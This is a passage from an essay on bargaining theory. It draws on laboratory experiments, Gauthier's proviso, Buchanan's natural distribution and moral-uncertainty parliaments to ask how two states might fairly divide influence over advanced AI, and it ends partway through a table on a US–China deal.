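A norm of equal division can prevent some bargaining failures and cause others. When the two farmers were in identical positions, 97 per cent of pairs agreed, nearly always on an equal division. When equal earnings would have left one farmer below their fallback, the odds of agreement were about 40 per cent lower, after Navarro and Veszteg controlled for other differences, including the gap between the fallbacks. In 64 per cent of the pairs that failed to agree, the farmer with the lower fallback refused to earn less than their partner, even though the partner's first offer would have left them better off than no deal. Navarro and Veszteg suspect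 that some people were showing that they, too, could block a deal.

The online experiment shows a similar pattern. Without a threat, about 95 per cent of pairs agreed when both fallbacks were 30, compared with 82 per cent when they were 60 and 30. That comparison is less informative because the unequal pairs also had a smaller surplus, 10 tokens instead of 40, so they lost less by not agreeing.

These refusals help explain why a strong party might settle for little more than its fallback. If B is likely to reject 0.25 as an insult, A may do better to offer 0.35 and keep 0.65 than to hold out for 0.75 and risk getting only its fallback of 0.6. On this account, the weaker side gains bargaining power from its willingness to lose money. The standard formulas leave this out because they assume that each party cares only about its own payoff.

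### When one side can destroy value

Heinicke and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when one party can make failure much worse. In two further versions of their experiment, one person in each pair held a "nuclear option". If the talks failed, the holder could reduce the other person's payoff to zero, but doing so also reduced the holder's own payoff to 9 tokens, from an ordinary fallback of at least 30. Pairs met only once, and the other person did not learn until the end of the experiment whether the holder had used the option, so holders could not build a reputation.

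A rational holder who cared only about money would never use such an option, and a partner who knew this would ignore it. Nash's theory of threats avoids this problem by letting each party commit in advance to carrying out its threat. The holders here could not commit, so any effect had to come from their partners' fear that they might act out of anger or spite.

That fear had some basis, though participants overestimated the danger in most situations. Fifteen per cent of holders used the option at least once, and holders were more likely to use it after a failure that left them with a low fallback and the other person with a high one. Of the participants asked, 44 per cent chose anger as the main reason a holder would use it, but the most common reasons among holders who had used it were retaliation (29 per cent) and curiosity (26 per cent).

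The option got holders somewhat better terms in the deals they made, but it did not raise their overall earnings. Their partners lost 2.5 tokens on average. The option raised the agreement rate by 10 percentage points in rounds where the fallbacks added up to more than 100 tokens, so that the pair would have earned more in total by not agreeing. The increase was 24 points in the version where holders had to arm the option before using it and could do so openly during the talks. The rate did not rise in rounds where a deal would have benefited both sides.

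Threatening benefited holders in one case that the average obscures. When the holder's fallback was 30 and the other person's was 60, holders who could arm the option openly earned nearly 7 tokens more than in the version without a threat, while their partners earned nearly 10 fewer. The partner in this case had a lot to lose and the holder had relatively little. State B is in the holder's position, so an ability to do damage could offset part of A's advantage, though the two states together would be worse off.

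### Why strong parties settle for less

Heinicke and colleagues suggest that one reason their stronger bargainers got so little of the surplus is that many people dislike unequal outcomes. This would also fit the farmers who gave up part of their fallbacks. The other leading explanation is that an even split is a focal point, an answer that both sides expect each other to think of. Two people who need to settle quickly may choose it because it is obvious, whether or not they think it fair.

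The Aberdeen results suggest that focal points play a large role. People responded much less to fallbacks when they had to make a single demand without knowing the other party's, which is when an obvious answer is most useful. Anbarci and Feltovich see no plausible reason why a dislike of inequality should depend on the bargaining procedure. But the online experiment ruled out an exact 50–50 split, and the stronger party still got hardly more than its fallback. Focal points and a dislike of inequality are probably both needed to explain the results, and they are hard to separate because a split can become focal when people consider it fair.

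People will also accept a lower combined chance of winning to reach a compromise, and concern for the other person does not explain why. Bone, Hey and Suckling (2006), in *What Price Compromise?*, had pairs of students at the University of York choose among three lotteries for a prize. In the paper's main illustration, one lottery gives the first person a 75 per cent chance of winning and the second person 25 per cent, another reverses the odds, and the third gives each of them 40 per cent. The third leaves a 20 per cent chance that neither wins, and Nash's conditions rule it out. Pairs in the experiment nevertheless chose a compromise of this sort rather often. Bone and colleagues show that caring about the other person's winnings should have made it less attractive, because it sometimes leaves both with nothing.

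### From students to states

The small stakes are the most obvious reason to doubt that these results apply to governments. The farmer in Paris who accepted 100 eggs instead of 180 gave up 80 cents. Moderate changes in the stakes made little difference in Anbarci and Feltovich's earlier experiment, but that is weak evidence about how a government would respond if asked to give up a tenth of the influence over advanced AI. Governments also have months to work out what their position is worth, and advisers to help them.

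Equal division also requires something both sides can see and count. In experiments from around 1980 that Bone and colleagues describe, pairs divided lottery tickets for prizes of different sizes. When both people knew the sizes, they often gave more tickets to the one with the smaller prize, so that their expected winnings were equal. States have no such common measure of influence over AI, and no state can be sure of another's fallback. A norm of equality would therefore be harder to apply, which could make raw power count for more than it did in the laboratory. The weaker party's refusal to accept a smaller share seems more likely to carry over, since a government may fear looking subordinate at least as much as a student does.

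Much could depend on what the two sides think they are dividing. Anbarci and Feltovich conjecture that if people received their fallbacks at the start and bargained only over the remainder, they would split it evenly, as the Nash solution recommends for the original problem. The two situations are almost the same mathematically, but the obvious even split is different. A would therefore want to bargain over the surplus of 0.3, since half of it would bring A to 0.75, while B would want to bargain over the whole unit.

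## Masters and slaves: removing coercion from the starting point

Whether A and B should bargain over the surplus or over the whole unit depends on whether A has a rightful claim to its fallback of 0.6. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argued that nobody can bring to a bargain what they gained by making the other party worse off, and that rational people would have no reason to keep a bargain that counted such gains. He illustrated this with a story about slavery.

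### The masters' offer

In the story, masters hold slaves by force, which is expensive for the masters and terrible for the slaves. The masters offer to end the coercion if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both groups would then be better off.

If the slaves accepted the offer, they would do better to break it once they were free. Suppose their work is worth 10 a year. The masters take 8 and spend 3 on guards and chains, which leaves them with 5. The slaves keep 2, but coercion does them harm equivalent to 2, which leaves them with nothing. Ending the coercion would save 5 in all, and the linear Nash formula splits that saving equally, so the masters would get 7.5 and the former slaves 2.5. But once the guards have gone, the former slaves can work for themselves and keep all 10, so they would give up 7.5 a year by honouring the bargain. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with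 and without the sword*, sums up Gauthier's conclusion that, without chains and guards, the slaves would walk away.

The masters could keep some guards in reserve, but they would then still be paying for part of the coercion they had hoped to save on, and the slaves would be serving out of fear rather than because of the agreement. The slaves accepted 2.5 only because their fallback was zero, and it was zero only because of the guards, so they have no reason to keep accepting 2.5 once the guards leave.

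### Buchanan's island

The economist James Buchanan began from the kind of position that Gauthier rules out. His book *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) includes a chapter, available as Econlib's *Constitutional Contract*, in which two people share an island without law. Each can gather food, guard it or steal the other's. Each puts more effort into guarding and stealing until doing more would not be worth it, given what the other is doing. Buchanan called the result, which need not be equal, the natural distribution, a term he took from Winston Bush. He thought the two could make contracts only after reaching it, because until then neither knows what he can expect without one.

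Both can then gain by disarming and spending the effort on food. But if one of them is far stronger, the contract may resemble slavery, with the weaker person working for the stronger in return for slightly more than he could keep in open conflict. Buchanan conceded that this was a "somewhat tortuous" interpretation of slavery, but said he included it to make the theory fully general. Meadowcroft stresses that Buchanan was explaining how institutions arise, not trying to justify them.

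As an explanation, the theory deals well with a problem that followers of John Locke tend to overlook. Locke's tradition gives people a right to what they produce. Suppose one of two islanders lives better by stealing than he could by his own work. Buchanan showed that he will refuse a rule under which each keeps what he produces, unless the other first compensates him for the difference. Britain similarly compensated slaveowners when it abolished slavery in its territories in 1833. The payment may have avoided a war like the American Civil War, but it went to the people who had done the harm.

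The same reasoning makes any settlement provisional. In the following chapter, Econlib's *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan wrote that the terms depend on real or perceived differences between people. People keep to an old contract while it gives them about what they could expect from a new one, so a shift in power weakens it. If everyone knows the eventual bargain will start from the results of a conflict, each person also has an unwelcome incentive to prepare more thoroughly for that conflict.

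### What the proviso compares

Gauthier replaced this starting point with one that meets a condition he called the proviso, which "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another" (quoted in Lehning, 1990, *Right constraints*). He adapted it from Robert Nozick's interpretation of Locke, who had said that anyone taking land from the commons must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

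Here, one person worsens another's situation if he leaves the other worse off than the other could have expected to be in his absence. An islander who steals his neighbour's food does this, because the neighbour would have been better off living alone. If he merely refuses to share his own food, he has only failed to make the neighbour better off, which the proviso allows. The proviso also allows a person to worsen someone else's situation when this is the only way to avoid worsening his own. Anyone who causes a loss owes full compensation, which means enough to cancel the loss but not necessarily the market price of what he took.

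Without the masters, the slaves would have had 10, and the masters would have had nothing from the slaves' work. If bargaining starts with the masters at 0 and the slaves at 10, there is no surplus left to divide. The masters can still hire servants, but they must offer something the servants want.

Gauthier also rejected the threat point, which was the starting point he attributed to the economist John Harsanyi. He disagreed with all these rivals more about where bargaining starts than about the formula. In 1986 he favoured a rule that minimises the largest concession, measuring each party's concession against what it could have hoped to gain. With two parties, this rule gives the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so from fallbacks of 0.6 and 0.1 it would still give A 0.75.

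Buchanan answered Gauthier in 1988. According to Meadowcroft, he argued that an arrangement is coercive only by comparison with an alternative that is really available. A slave who could not survive alone has no such alternative. Buchanan thought that an independent life was a "fantasy" while the master was there, even for a slave who could have survived alone before his capture. This describes the slave's options fairly, but as a test of coercion it implies that a master who destroyed every alternative would not be coercing his slave, while one who left some would be. Gauthier avoids this result by comparing the slave's position with what it would be if the master were absent. Meadowcroft instead proposes that Buchanan's theory include a right to leave.

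### What A gains by building alone

The proviso would split A's fallback of 0.6 into two parts. One part comes from A's own production, such as the medicines and economic growth that its AI would provide even if B did not exist. The other part comes from dominating B. A could use its AI to dictate terms of trade, for example, or to break into B's military networks. A's hurried project also exposes B to accidents.

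Suppose that, without A, B would be as well off as with 0.3 of the influence under an agreement. A's solo project reduces this to 0.1. Half of this loss comes from the accident risk and half from A's domination of B. Suppose also that 0.2 of A's 0.6 comes from dominating B.

| What the starting point leaves out | Starting point (A, B) | A's share under the linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.75 |
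| The accident risk to B | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.7 |
| The accident risk, and what A gains and B loses through domination | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.55 |

On these numbers, A keeps only the small part of its advantage over an even split that comes from being more productive. Real facts would be much harder to sort, starting with the accident risk. A gains nothing from B's exposure to that risk and would build the same way if B did not exist, so A is not obviously bettering itself *through* an interaction with B. Another of Gauthier's formulations, which Lehning also quotes, forbids worsening anyone's situation except to avoid worsening one's own, and this seems to cover the risk. The requirement of full compensation seems to cover it too, though A could hardly compensate B for a catastrophe that ruined them both.

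A is also hard to imagine without B. Gauthier thought the comparison had a natural basis because a person brings her own body and skills to any situation. But A's AI programme may depend on foreign engineers, imported machinery and published research, some of it from B. Trade raises a similar problem. If A's AI lets A's firms drive B's exporters out of other markets, B is worse off than it would have been without A, but A could say that this is ordinary competition.

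The proviso is least helpful when both states could build advanced AI. Each would control all of it if the other were absent, but they cannot both use full control as their fallback when bargaining over how to divide it. Braithwaite's musicians have the same problem, since each would play undisturbed every evening if the other moved out. Buchanan noticed a version of it on his island, where each person finds less food because the other is looking for it too. The exception for self-protection adds to the problem, because each state in a race can say that it must get ahead to avoid being dominated, which makes it very hard to tell which of them is taking advantage.

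### Why A would refuse 0.55

With a share of 0.55, as with an even split, A would do better alone, even if everyone accepted the division as fair. Philosophers who apply the formula to moral theories can stipulate whatever disagreement point seems fair because theories, unlike states, cannot leave the talks.

This limits what any normative disagreement point can do. Appeals to fairness can bring A down from 0.75 to 0.6, but no further unless A's real alternatives get worse or A accepts a moral constraint that leaves it worse off. For example, if A needed foreign equipment that suppliers would not sell, and building alone was therefore worth only 0.5, A could accept an even split at no loss.

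Gauthier meant the proviso as a moral constraint on how people treat each other before they bargain. If A accepted it, A would refrain from dominating B even if the talks failed. A would then have only 0.4 without an agreement, and would gain by accepting 0.55 or even 0.5. But if A applied the proviso only to calculate shares within the talks, it could still get 0.6 without an agreement and would lose by accepting either share.

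B may still decide to give A 0.6, which leaves B with 0.4, four times what it would have if the talks failed. The extra 0.05 above A's fair share, or 0.1 above an even split, would be a concession to secure A's participation, much like the one Buchanan's thief demands. B could reasonably make that concession without agreeing that A deserves it.

### Whether the proviso assumes what it should prove

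Gauthier wanted to derive morality from the choices of self-interested people, but the proviso looks like a moral rule assumed beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes this as a general difficulty for theories of this type. If the theorist needs moral rules to make the starting point fair, it is unclear what the agreement adds. Without such rules, the parties may divide things by threat advantage, which was Rawls's complaint.

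In Gauthier's theory, people arrive at the bargain with rights to their abilities and to what their labour produces, and they never bargain over those rights. Lehning thinks Gauthier's arguments for this are circular, and suggests adding an earlier agreement in which people decide what rights they have. That would make the theory more consistently contractual, but the earlier agreement would also need a disagreement point, which would raise the same dispute again.

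Gauthier had two replies. The first is the lesson of the masters and slaves, that people will not willingly keep an agreement that builds in the results of coercion. Those who want willing cooperation therefore have a practical reason to accept the proviso. For the second, Gauthier imagined someone choosing who knows that she is a particular person with particular abilities, but not which one. She would want to gain from dealing with others, and he argued that she would therefore forbid anyone to benefit themselves by making others worse off. This reply is less useful against the objection, because it already requires her to choose impartially. According to the encyclopedia, Thrasher argued in 2014 that contractarians are not entitled to assume that the parties are symmetrically placed, and Thoma defended assumptions of that kind in 2015.

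*Liberties, Not Rights*, a paper on Gauthier and Nozick, raises a narrower challenge to Gauthier's account of property. It accepts his moral principles for the sake of argument, but argues that they would give people wide freedom to use physical things and few rights to stop others from interfering, which falls short of ownership. If that is correct, A may run its data centres but cannot treat exclusive control of them as part of its starting point.

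Gauthier's own defence of exclusive possession would not help A much either. He argued that secure ownership lets people specialise and trade, so that everyone benefits. But in the example, A's exclusive control of advanced AI leaves B with 0.1, whereas B would have had 0.3 without A.

### Unequal talents and unequal states

The proviso removes gains from coercion but leaves other inequalities in place. A talented person may bargain from a better position than an untalented one, as long as neither has harmed the other. The proviso also would not help the hungry worker in Sen's example, who would be just as hungry if the firm did not exist. Gauthier's theory therefore depends on the distinction between coercing someone with violence and persuading them with the threat of poverty, which is a fine line according to the encyclopedia.

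Unlike Rawls, Gauthier did not regard natural talents as morally arbitrary. He thought people's abilities are part of what makes them agents, and that a principle that ignored them would not be about human beings as they act in the world. He also thought Rawls's approach allowed the less talented to take advantage of the more talented. Lehning answers that talents produce very little outside social cooperation, so the two groups depend on each other. He adds that Gauthier is selective, because he lets people bring unequal mental abilities into the bargaining but assumes that they all bargain equally well, an assumption that seems to be there mainly to keep the procedure fair.

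It is unclear what would count as a state's natural assets. In a lecture that Lehning quotes, Gauthier said that people may bring only their natural assets to the bargain, and must leave behind any advantages that the workings of society have given them. That distinction is at least intelligible for an individual, but A's lead in AI probably owes a great deal to alliances, trade rules, immigration and past wars. If those count as the workings of an international society, a strict reading of Gauthier would remove much of the 0.4 that the proviso seemed to leave A, and bring the starting point closer to Rawls's. If they count as A's own achievements, A keeps the advantage they gave it. Gauthier's theory was written for persons and gives little guidance on which interpretation is right.

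### Whether the strong have a reason to comply

Gauthier's main argument for why a strong party should accept any of this is about reputation. As Koons (1994) explains, the argument assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge imperfectly, but better than by guessing, whether someone is disposed to keep agreements. People who seem trustworthy get more offers of cooperation, and the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Gauthier also thought that rational people would comply only "narrowly", keeping agreements that are roughly fair and refusing the rest. If B were known to do this, A could not count on an agreement that gave it 0.75.

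This gives A a selfish reason to ask for less. Suppose A would have to dismantle its national project after signing, and so would be left with only 0.3 if B later broke the agreement. A secure share of 0.65 is then better for A than a share of 0.75 unless B is more than about 78 per cent likely to honour the larger share. But this reasoning gives A no reason to accept less than 0.6, which it can get without relying on B.

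Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman, whose objection Koons discusses, thought that Gauthier had accepted narrow compliance too quickly. A person who keeps unfair agreements can still gain from them, just as B would rather have 0.25 than 0.1. Many of the farmers in Paris and Tokyo turned down profitable but unequal offers, so narrow compliance is at least psychologically realistic. It may still not be rational, especially for a government that may not get a second offer.

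In 2013, according to the encyclopedia, Gauthier stopped treating the foundation of morality as a bargaining problem and instead described people as rational cooperators, who do not want to leave any benefits of cooperation unused. They choose the arrangement that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, measuring each person's gain from what they would have with none of the benefits of cooperation. This gives A a reason to cooperate that does not depend on its bargaining strength, but the result still depends on the baseline. The new principle gives A 0.75 if gains are measured from (0.6, 0.1), but only 0.55 if they are measured from (0.4, 0.3). In the second case, A still has to be persuaded that 0.55 is better than acting alone.

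The argument from stability also has an exception. Gauthier held that cooperation without the proviso *tends* to be unstable, and that where it lasts, it depends on things such as ideology, entrenched history and "differential technologies". Advanced AI could be such a technology. The masters in his story wanted a bargain because guards were expensive and they needed the slaves' work. If AI systems did both the guarding and the work, the masters would save little by offering better terms and would have less need for the slaves' cooperation.

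## Moral theories bargaining within one person

Rawls and Gauthier both wanted a fair starting point for parties who already had something to fall back on. The same problem comes up in the study of moral uncertainty, but there the parties are moral theories that one person is trying to choose between, so they have nothing to fall back on.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that only human welfare matters, a 30 per cent chance that pigs' welfare matters too but clams' doesn't, a 10 per cent chance that all animals' welfare matters, and a 20 per cent chance that eating pork is forbidden. If she acts on the likeliest theory, she will eat the pie, although she is 60 per cent sure that this is wrong. The most popular alternative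 is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Kira would score each dish by how strongly each theory favours it, then average the scores, giving more weight to more probable theories. But this requires a single scale for theories that may have little in common, and a very unlikely theory can dominate the decision if its stakes are high enough.

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a moral parliament instead. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Under majority rule, a theory with 51 of the 100 delegates could win every vote. So Bostrom, who developed the idea with Toby Ord, added a trick: the delegates believe that an option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins. The trick changes the disagreement point. The majority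 now thinks that without a deal it has only a 51 per cent chance of getting the option it wants, so it has a reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord expect that Kira's delegates would settle on the curry, which many of them would not choose first but none would strongly oppose.

Delegates might still use threats. In a comment reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom wanted to stipulate that they do not engage in blackmail. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) considers letting the more probable theory overpower the other, and gives two reasons why this should be rare. First, each theory is entitled to its share of the person's time and money. Second, a theory that loses today can refuse to cooperate later, when the winner wants something from it. Between states, the second reason would no longer apply if A's AI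 left B with nothing that A wanted.

### What happens if the theories fail to agree

Negotiation between moral theories is only a metaphor, so nothing happens when it stops, whereas if two states stop negotiating, one of them may build the AI. The modeller therefore has to stipulate the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three reasonably natural choices, and treat the task as finding one with which the model yields satisfactory advice.

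One choice of disagreement point is each theory's worst result among the available options. This can reproduce threat advantage, even though it seems neutral. In one example, Abdullah is choosing among four grant proposals and is unsure whether the welfare of all sentient animals counts or only that of humans.

| Proposal | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
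| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease in one area | 15 | 9 |
| Testing random chemicals on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah finds the two theories equally likely. Without the rat proposal, the worst results are 10 on the theory that counts animals and 0 on the humans-only theory, and the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease. Adding the rat proposal lowers the 10 to −50. The Nash product is then 600 for the cash and 585 for eradicating the disease, so the Nash solution becomes the cash, the best option on the humans-only theory. Nobody would ever fund the rat tests, but listing them works like a threat against the theory that counts animals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by removing any option that another option beats on one theory and at least matches on the other, before they look for the worst results.

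The disagreement point can also come from outside the list of options, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. Such a default may be far worse for one theory than for another. Suppose a person is 99 per cent confident in one theory, which values its favourite of two options at 1 and the other at 0. The 1 per cent theory prefers the other option and rates doing nothing exactly as bad as its rival's favourite. Under a condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive, the 1 per cent theory gets its way completely if the 99 per cent theory values doing nothing at less than −99. The case is extreme, but it shows that a party with a bad enough disagreement payoff can lose completely even with a bargaining weight of 0.99.

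The remaining choice is the *random dictator point*, the expected result of a lottery that picks one theory to decide everything, with each theory's chance of being picked equal to its probability. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought this fairly natural, because it is what would happen if the theories made no trades. It also gives an unlikely theory something to bargain with, without letting it use the damage that a breakdown would do to others as leverage.

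### When bargaining leads back to the lottery

With only two options, the worst-case point and the random dictator point give the same answer. Suppose each theory prefers a different option, and choose units so that each values its favourite at 1 and the other option at 0. The worst-case point is then (0, 0). If the person picks the first option with probability q, the two theories get q and 1 − q. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the theories' probabilities, p and 1 − p, as bargaining weights, so the quantity to maximise is

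q^p (1 − q)^(1 − p)

The Nash product is largest when q = p, so the Nash solution is to draw lots, with each theory's chance equal to its probability. This is the random dictator lottery. Using that lottery as the disagreement point gives the same result, since neither theory can then gain without the other losing.

This changes if a third option is a good compromise, worth 0.7 to both theories. With the worst-case disagreement point, the Nash solution then selects that option whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7. An even lottery between the two favourites would be worth only 0.5 to each theory.

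### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's verdict

The 2019 draft tentatively concludes that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Two problems count against bargaining, and neither depends much on the disagreement point.

Many people who are unsure whether to give to the poor or to animals want to split their donation, and the Nash solution can recommend this. But under that solution, a suitably weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one cause is just as good, and people who want to split their donations generally don't think so.

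The answer also depends on how many decisions the theories bargain over at once. Suppose Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between utilitarianism, which gives much more weight to the donation, and common-sense morality, which gives much more weight to the killing. If she takes the decisions separately, the model implies that she should toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, each theory concedes the decision to which it gives less weight, so she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no principled reason to stop combining decisions before she has a plan for her whole life, which would be impractical. States face a similar question when they decide whether to negotiate over AI alone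 or together with trade and security.

The version published in 2024 is more favourable, saying that bargaining is not obviously superior to maximising expected choiceworthiness, but "neither is it clearly inferior". *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) quotes this judgment and defends bargaining. It answers the problem about Jenny by letting the theories bargain over whatever plans she can decide on now. Since she can easily decide both questions together, she should do so.

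### The moral marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues also propose a different disagreement point. In their *moral marketplace*, each theory begins with a share of the person's resources proportional to its probability, which it can spend independently. Two theories make a deal only if it is better for both than spending their shares separately.

Their main example is about Jane, who is giving away her savings. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, the values are

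total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a deal, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception. The two programmes cancel out, and both theories value the result at 0. The product of the theories' gains is therefore

(10f − 10c + 3m)(−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²

which is largest when m = 1. Jane should give everything to malaria prevention. Neither theory ranks this first, but it is worth 3 to each of them.

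The result changes if Jane is more confident in one theory, say 75 per cent in total utilitarianism. If she spends each theory's share as that theory recommends, the result is worth 5 to total utilitarianism and −5 to anti-natalism. Giving everything to malaria would now be worse for total utilitarianism than no deal. With the same formulas, the Nash solution gives about 45 per cent of the money to fertility and 55 per cent to malaria. Total utilitarianism gets better terms because its share is larger, just as A gets better terms from a better fallback.

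Kaczmarek and colleagues give both theories equal bargaining weights, so a theory's probability matters only through the disagreement point. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, a theory's probability always affects the weights, and it also affects the disagreement point if that point is the random dictator lottery.

Some things can't be divided like savings. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the probability the person assigns to that theory. Suppose a rescuer can block one flooding mineshaft and save 10 giraffes, block another and save 20 canaries, or block neither and save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory values a canary's life as highly as a giraffe's, and the other values it a quarter as much. If the rescuer finds the theories equally likely, a coin toss between the shafts is worth 15 to the first theory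 and 7.5 to the second, but blocking neither is worth 18 and 9. (The paper prints the last two values as 16 and 8, apparently by mistake.) Both theories would therefore give up their tickets for the compromise. Where no such compromise exists, Kaczmarek and colleagues leave it open whether the person should actually draw lots or take the option most likely to win.

That last choice would matter a great deal for states, because if the AI could not be shared and A had a 51 per cent chance of winning, taking the likeliest result would give A everything. Bostrom's parliament can use a similar rule only because its imaginary delegates don't know about it. Governments would know the rule, and a state with the better odds would have no reason to compromise.

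### Giving state B a stake

Suppose A and B use an equal-chance lottery as their disagreement point, with the winner controlling all the AI. In the linear example, the lottery is worth 0.5 to each. They have nothing to gain from an agreement, so they split influence evenly.

In the curved example, where B is the more cautious state, an even chance of total control is also worth 0.5 to each on its own scale. The Nash solution then maximises

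(x − 0.5)(√(1 − x) − 0.5)

where x is A's share, and gives A 0.631. When A could get 0.5 alone and B had nothing to fall back on, A got 0.833. A's disagreement payoff is 0.5 in both cases, so the whole difference comes from giving B a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0. The lottery helps B without taking anything away from A's fallback.

This makes the lottery easier for A to accept in the curved example. A would prefer 0.833, but 0.631 is better than the 0.5 it could get alone. In the linear example, A would refuse an even split, as it would other fair divisions, because building alone is worth 0.6 to it.

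Even with the lottery, A still gets 0.131 more than half, because B is more averse to the risk of losing the draw. Removing that advantage would require a change like Barry's, which divides influence itself equally.

### How power can return through the weights

An arbitrator could set both fallbacks to zero and still give A everything its power would have won, by giving A more weight. In the linear example, with weights of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, maximising x^0.75 (1 − x)^0.25 gives A 0.75, the same share it got from equal weights and fallbacks of 0.6 and 0.1. The calculation is the same as for two theories and two options, with influence in place of probability. In the curved example, weights of about 0.71 and 0.29 with zero fallbacks give A the same 0.833 as its real advantage did.

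| Disagreement point | Weights (A, B) | A's share, linear | A's share, curved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Lottery, equal chances | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.631 |
| Zero for both | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| Lottery, 75% chance for A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.853 |
| Lottery, 75% chance for A | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.895 |

Unequal odds in the lottery have nearly the same effect as unequal weights, so using both can count the same advantage twice, as the last row shows for the curved example. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly argued that if the lottery already favours the more probable moral theory, the two theories should have equal weights in the bargaining.

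In a real agreement, the weights might be votes on the board of a joint AI project. A could accept that its ability to build alone was irrelevant to the division, and still ask for three-quarters of the votes because it has more experience or has invested more. Experience and investment may be real contributions, but they may also be what allows A to build alone.

### What could justify the numbers

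If a person gives a moral theory a weight of 0.75, they think it is 75 per cent likely to be true. A state's weight has no equivalent meaning, because having more data centres does not make state A more likely to be right about how to use AI.

Several other principles could set the weights. If each state counts equally, A's weight is 0.5. If each person counts equally and B has three times A's population, A's weight is 0.25. If the weights reflect each state's chance of winning a race to build the AI, A's might be 0.75 or more, which rewards power even though fallbacks play no part in the calculation. Each state would probably prefer the principle that favours it.

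The strongest case for equal chances probably comes from Rawls (1993). *The Law of Peoples* applies the original position to representatives of peoples, first liberal democratic ones and then those he called decent hierarchical peoples. Behind the veil of ignorance, these representatives would have good reason to reject a lottery weighted by power. But the principles Rawls derived protect sovereignty and a limited set of human rights. They do not cover how to divide control of a technology, or whether a large people and a small one should have the same chance of controlling it.

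The marketplace has a different justification, which is that each party may bring what it is entitled to. This works for Jane because the money is hers and none of her theories has an earlier claim to it. But A would say that it already owns its data centres and research. If the market accepted those claims, A would start with most of what the two states were supposed to be dividing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test a disagreement point by whether it leads to satisfactory answers. That test also requires people to be able to recognise a satisfactory answer independently, but A and B disagree about which answers are satisfactory.

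Jane can also settle the matter by deciding how to think about her own choices. No one has that authority over A and B, so they would have to agree on the stipulation themselves, and each would still have its real fallback while they negotiated. In the linear example with zero fallbacks, A's share equals its weight, so A would reject any weight for itself below 0.6, and B would reject any weight for A above 0.9. These are the same limits as in direct bargaining over shares, so negotiating over weights doesn't protect B unless both states first accept a principle for choosing the weights.

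One way to judge a proposed principle is to ask whether it would still give A the same weight if A could no longer build alone. A weight based on population would not change, and one based on investment might not either, provided A had put its resources into the joint project. But if A gets 0.75 only because it would otherwise walk out, the weight is a concession to A's power, and B would have reason to ask for a new one if that power declined.

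## A United States–China deal made before either leads

If neither the United States nor China knows who would win a race to advanced AI, each faces a real lottery, unlike the imaginary one used in moral theories. The research group Forethought based its March 2026 case for an early US–China deal on this uncertainty. Its paper assumes that without a deal, one of the two countries will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and that both countries agree on each side's chances of gaining it.

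### Even odds

In the paper's example, each country holds 10 units of resources today. The winner of the race would control 10,000 units, and the loser would have 1. Both countries value resources by their base-10 logarithm, so each tenfold increase adds 1 to the value. One unit has a value of 0, 10 units have a value of 1, and 10,000 units have a value of 4. If the United States wins with probability p, the disagreement payoffs, which are the expected values of racing, are 4p for the United States and 4(1 − p) for China.

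At even odds, the race is worth 2 to each side, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split of the 10,000 units gives each side 5,000, or fifty times as much. Each side would prefer a deal to racing if it got more than 100 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 units to bargain over.

Both countries would accept an equal split even when the odds are quite uneven. The value of 5,000 units is about 3.7 and the value of racing is 4p, so the United States prefers the split as long as p, its chance of winning, is below about 92 per cent. The same limit applies to China, so both accept an equal split only if the US chance is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

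This wide range depends on how much the two countries fear losing. If they valued resources by the square root instead, both would accept an equal split only if each had between about a 30 and 70 per cent chance of winning. If they valued resources in proportion to the amount, a deal would create no surplus, because a 60 per cent chance of everything would be worth as much as 60 per cent for certain.

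### What the favourite gets

A side with a 90 per cent chance of winning would accept half, but it has no reason to settle for that if it can bargain for more. The table shows what the favourite would get under the Nash solution and under an equal split of the surplus units.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the other side accepts | Surplus | Favourite's share, Nash | Favourite's share, surplus halved |
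|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 60% | 251 | 40 | 9,709 | 5,940 | 5,110 |
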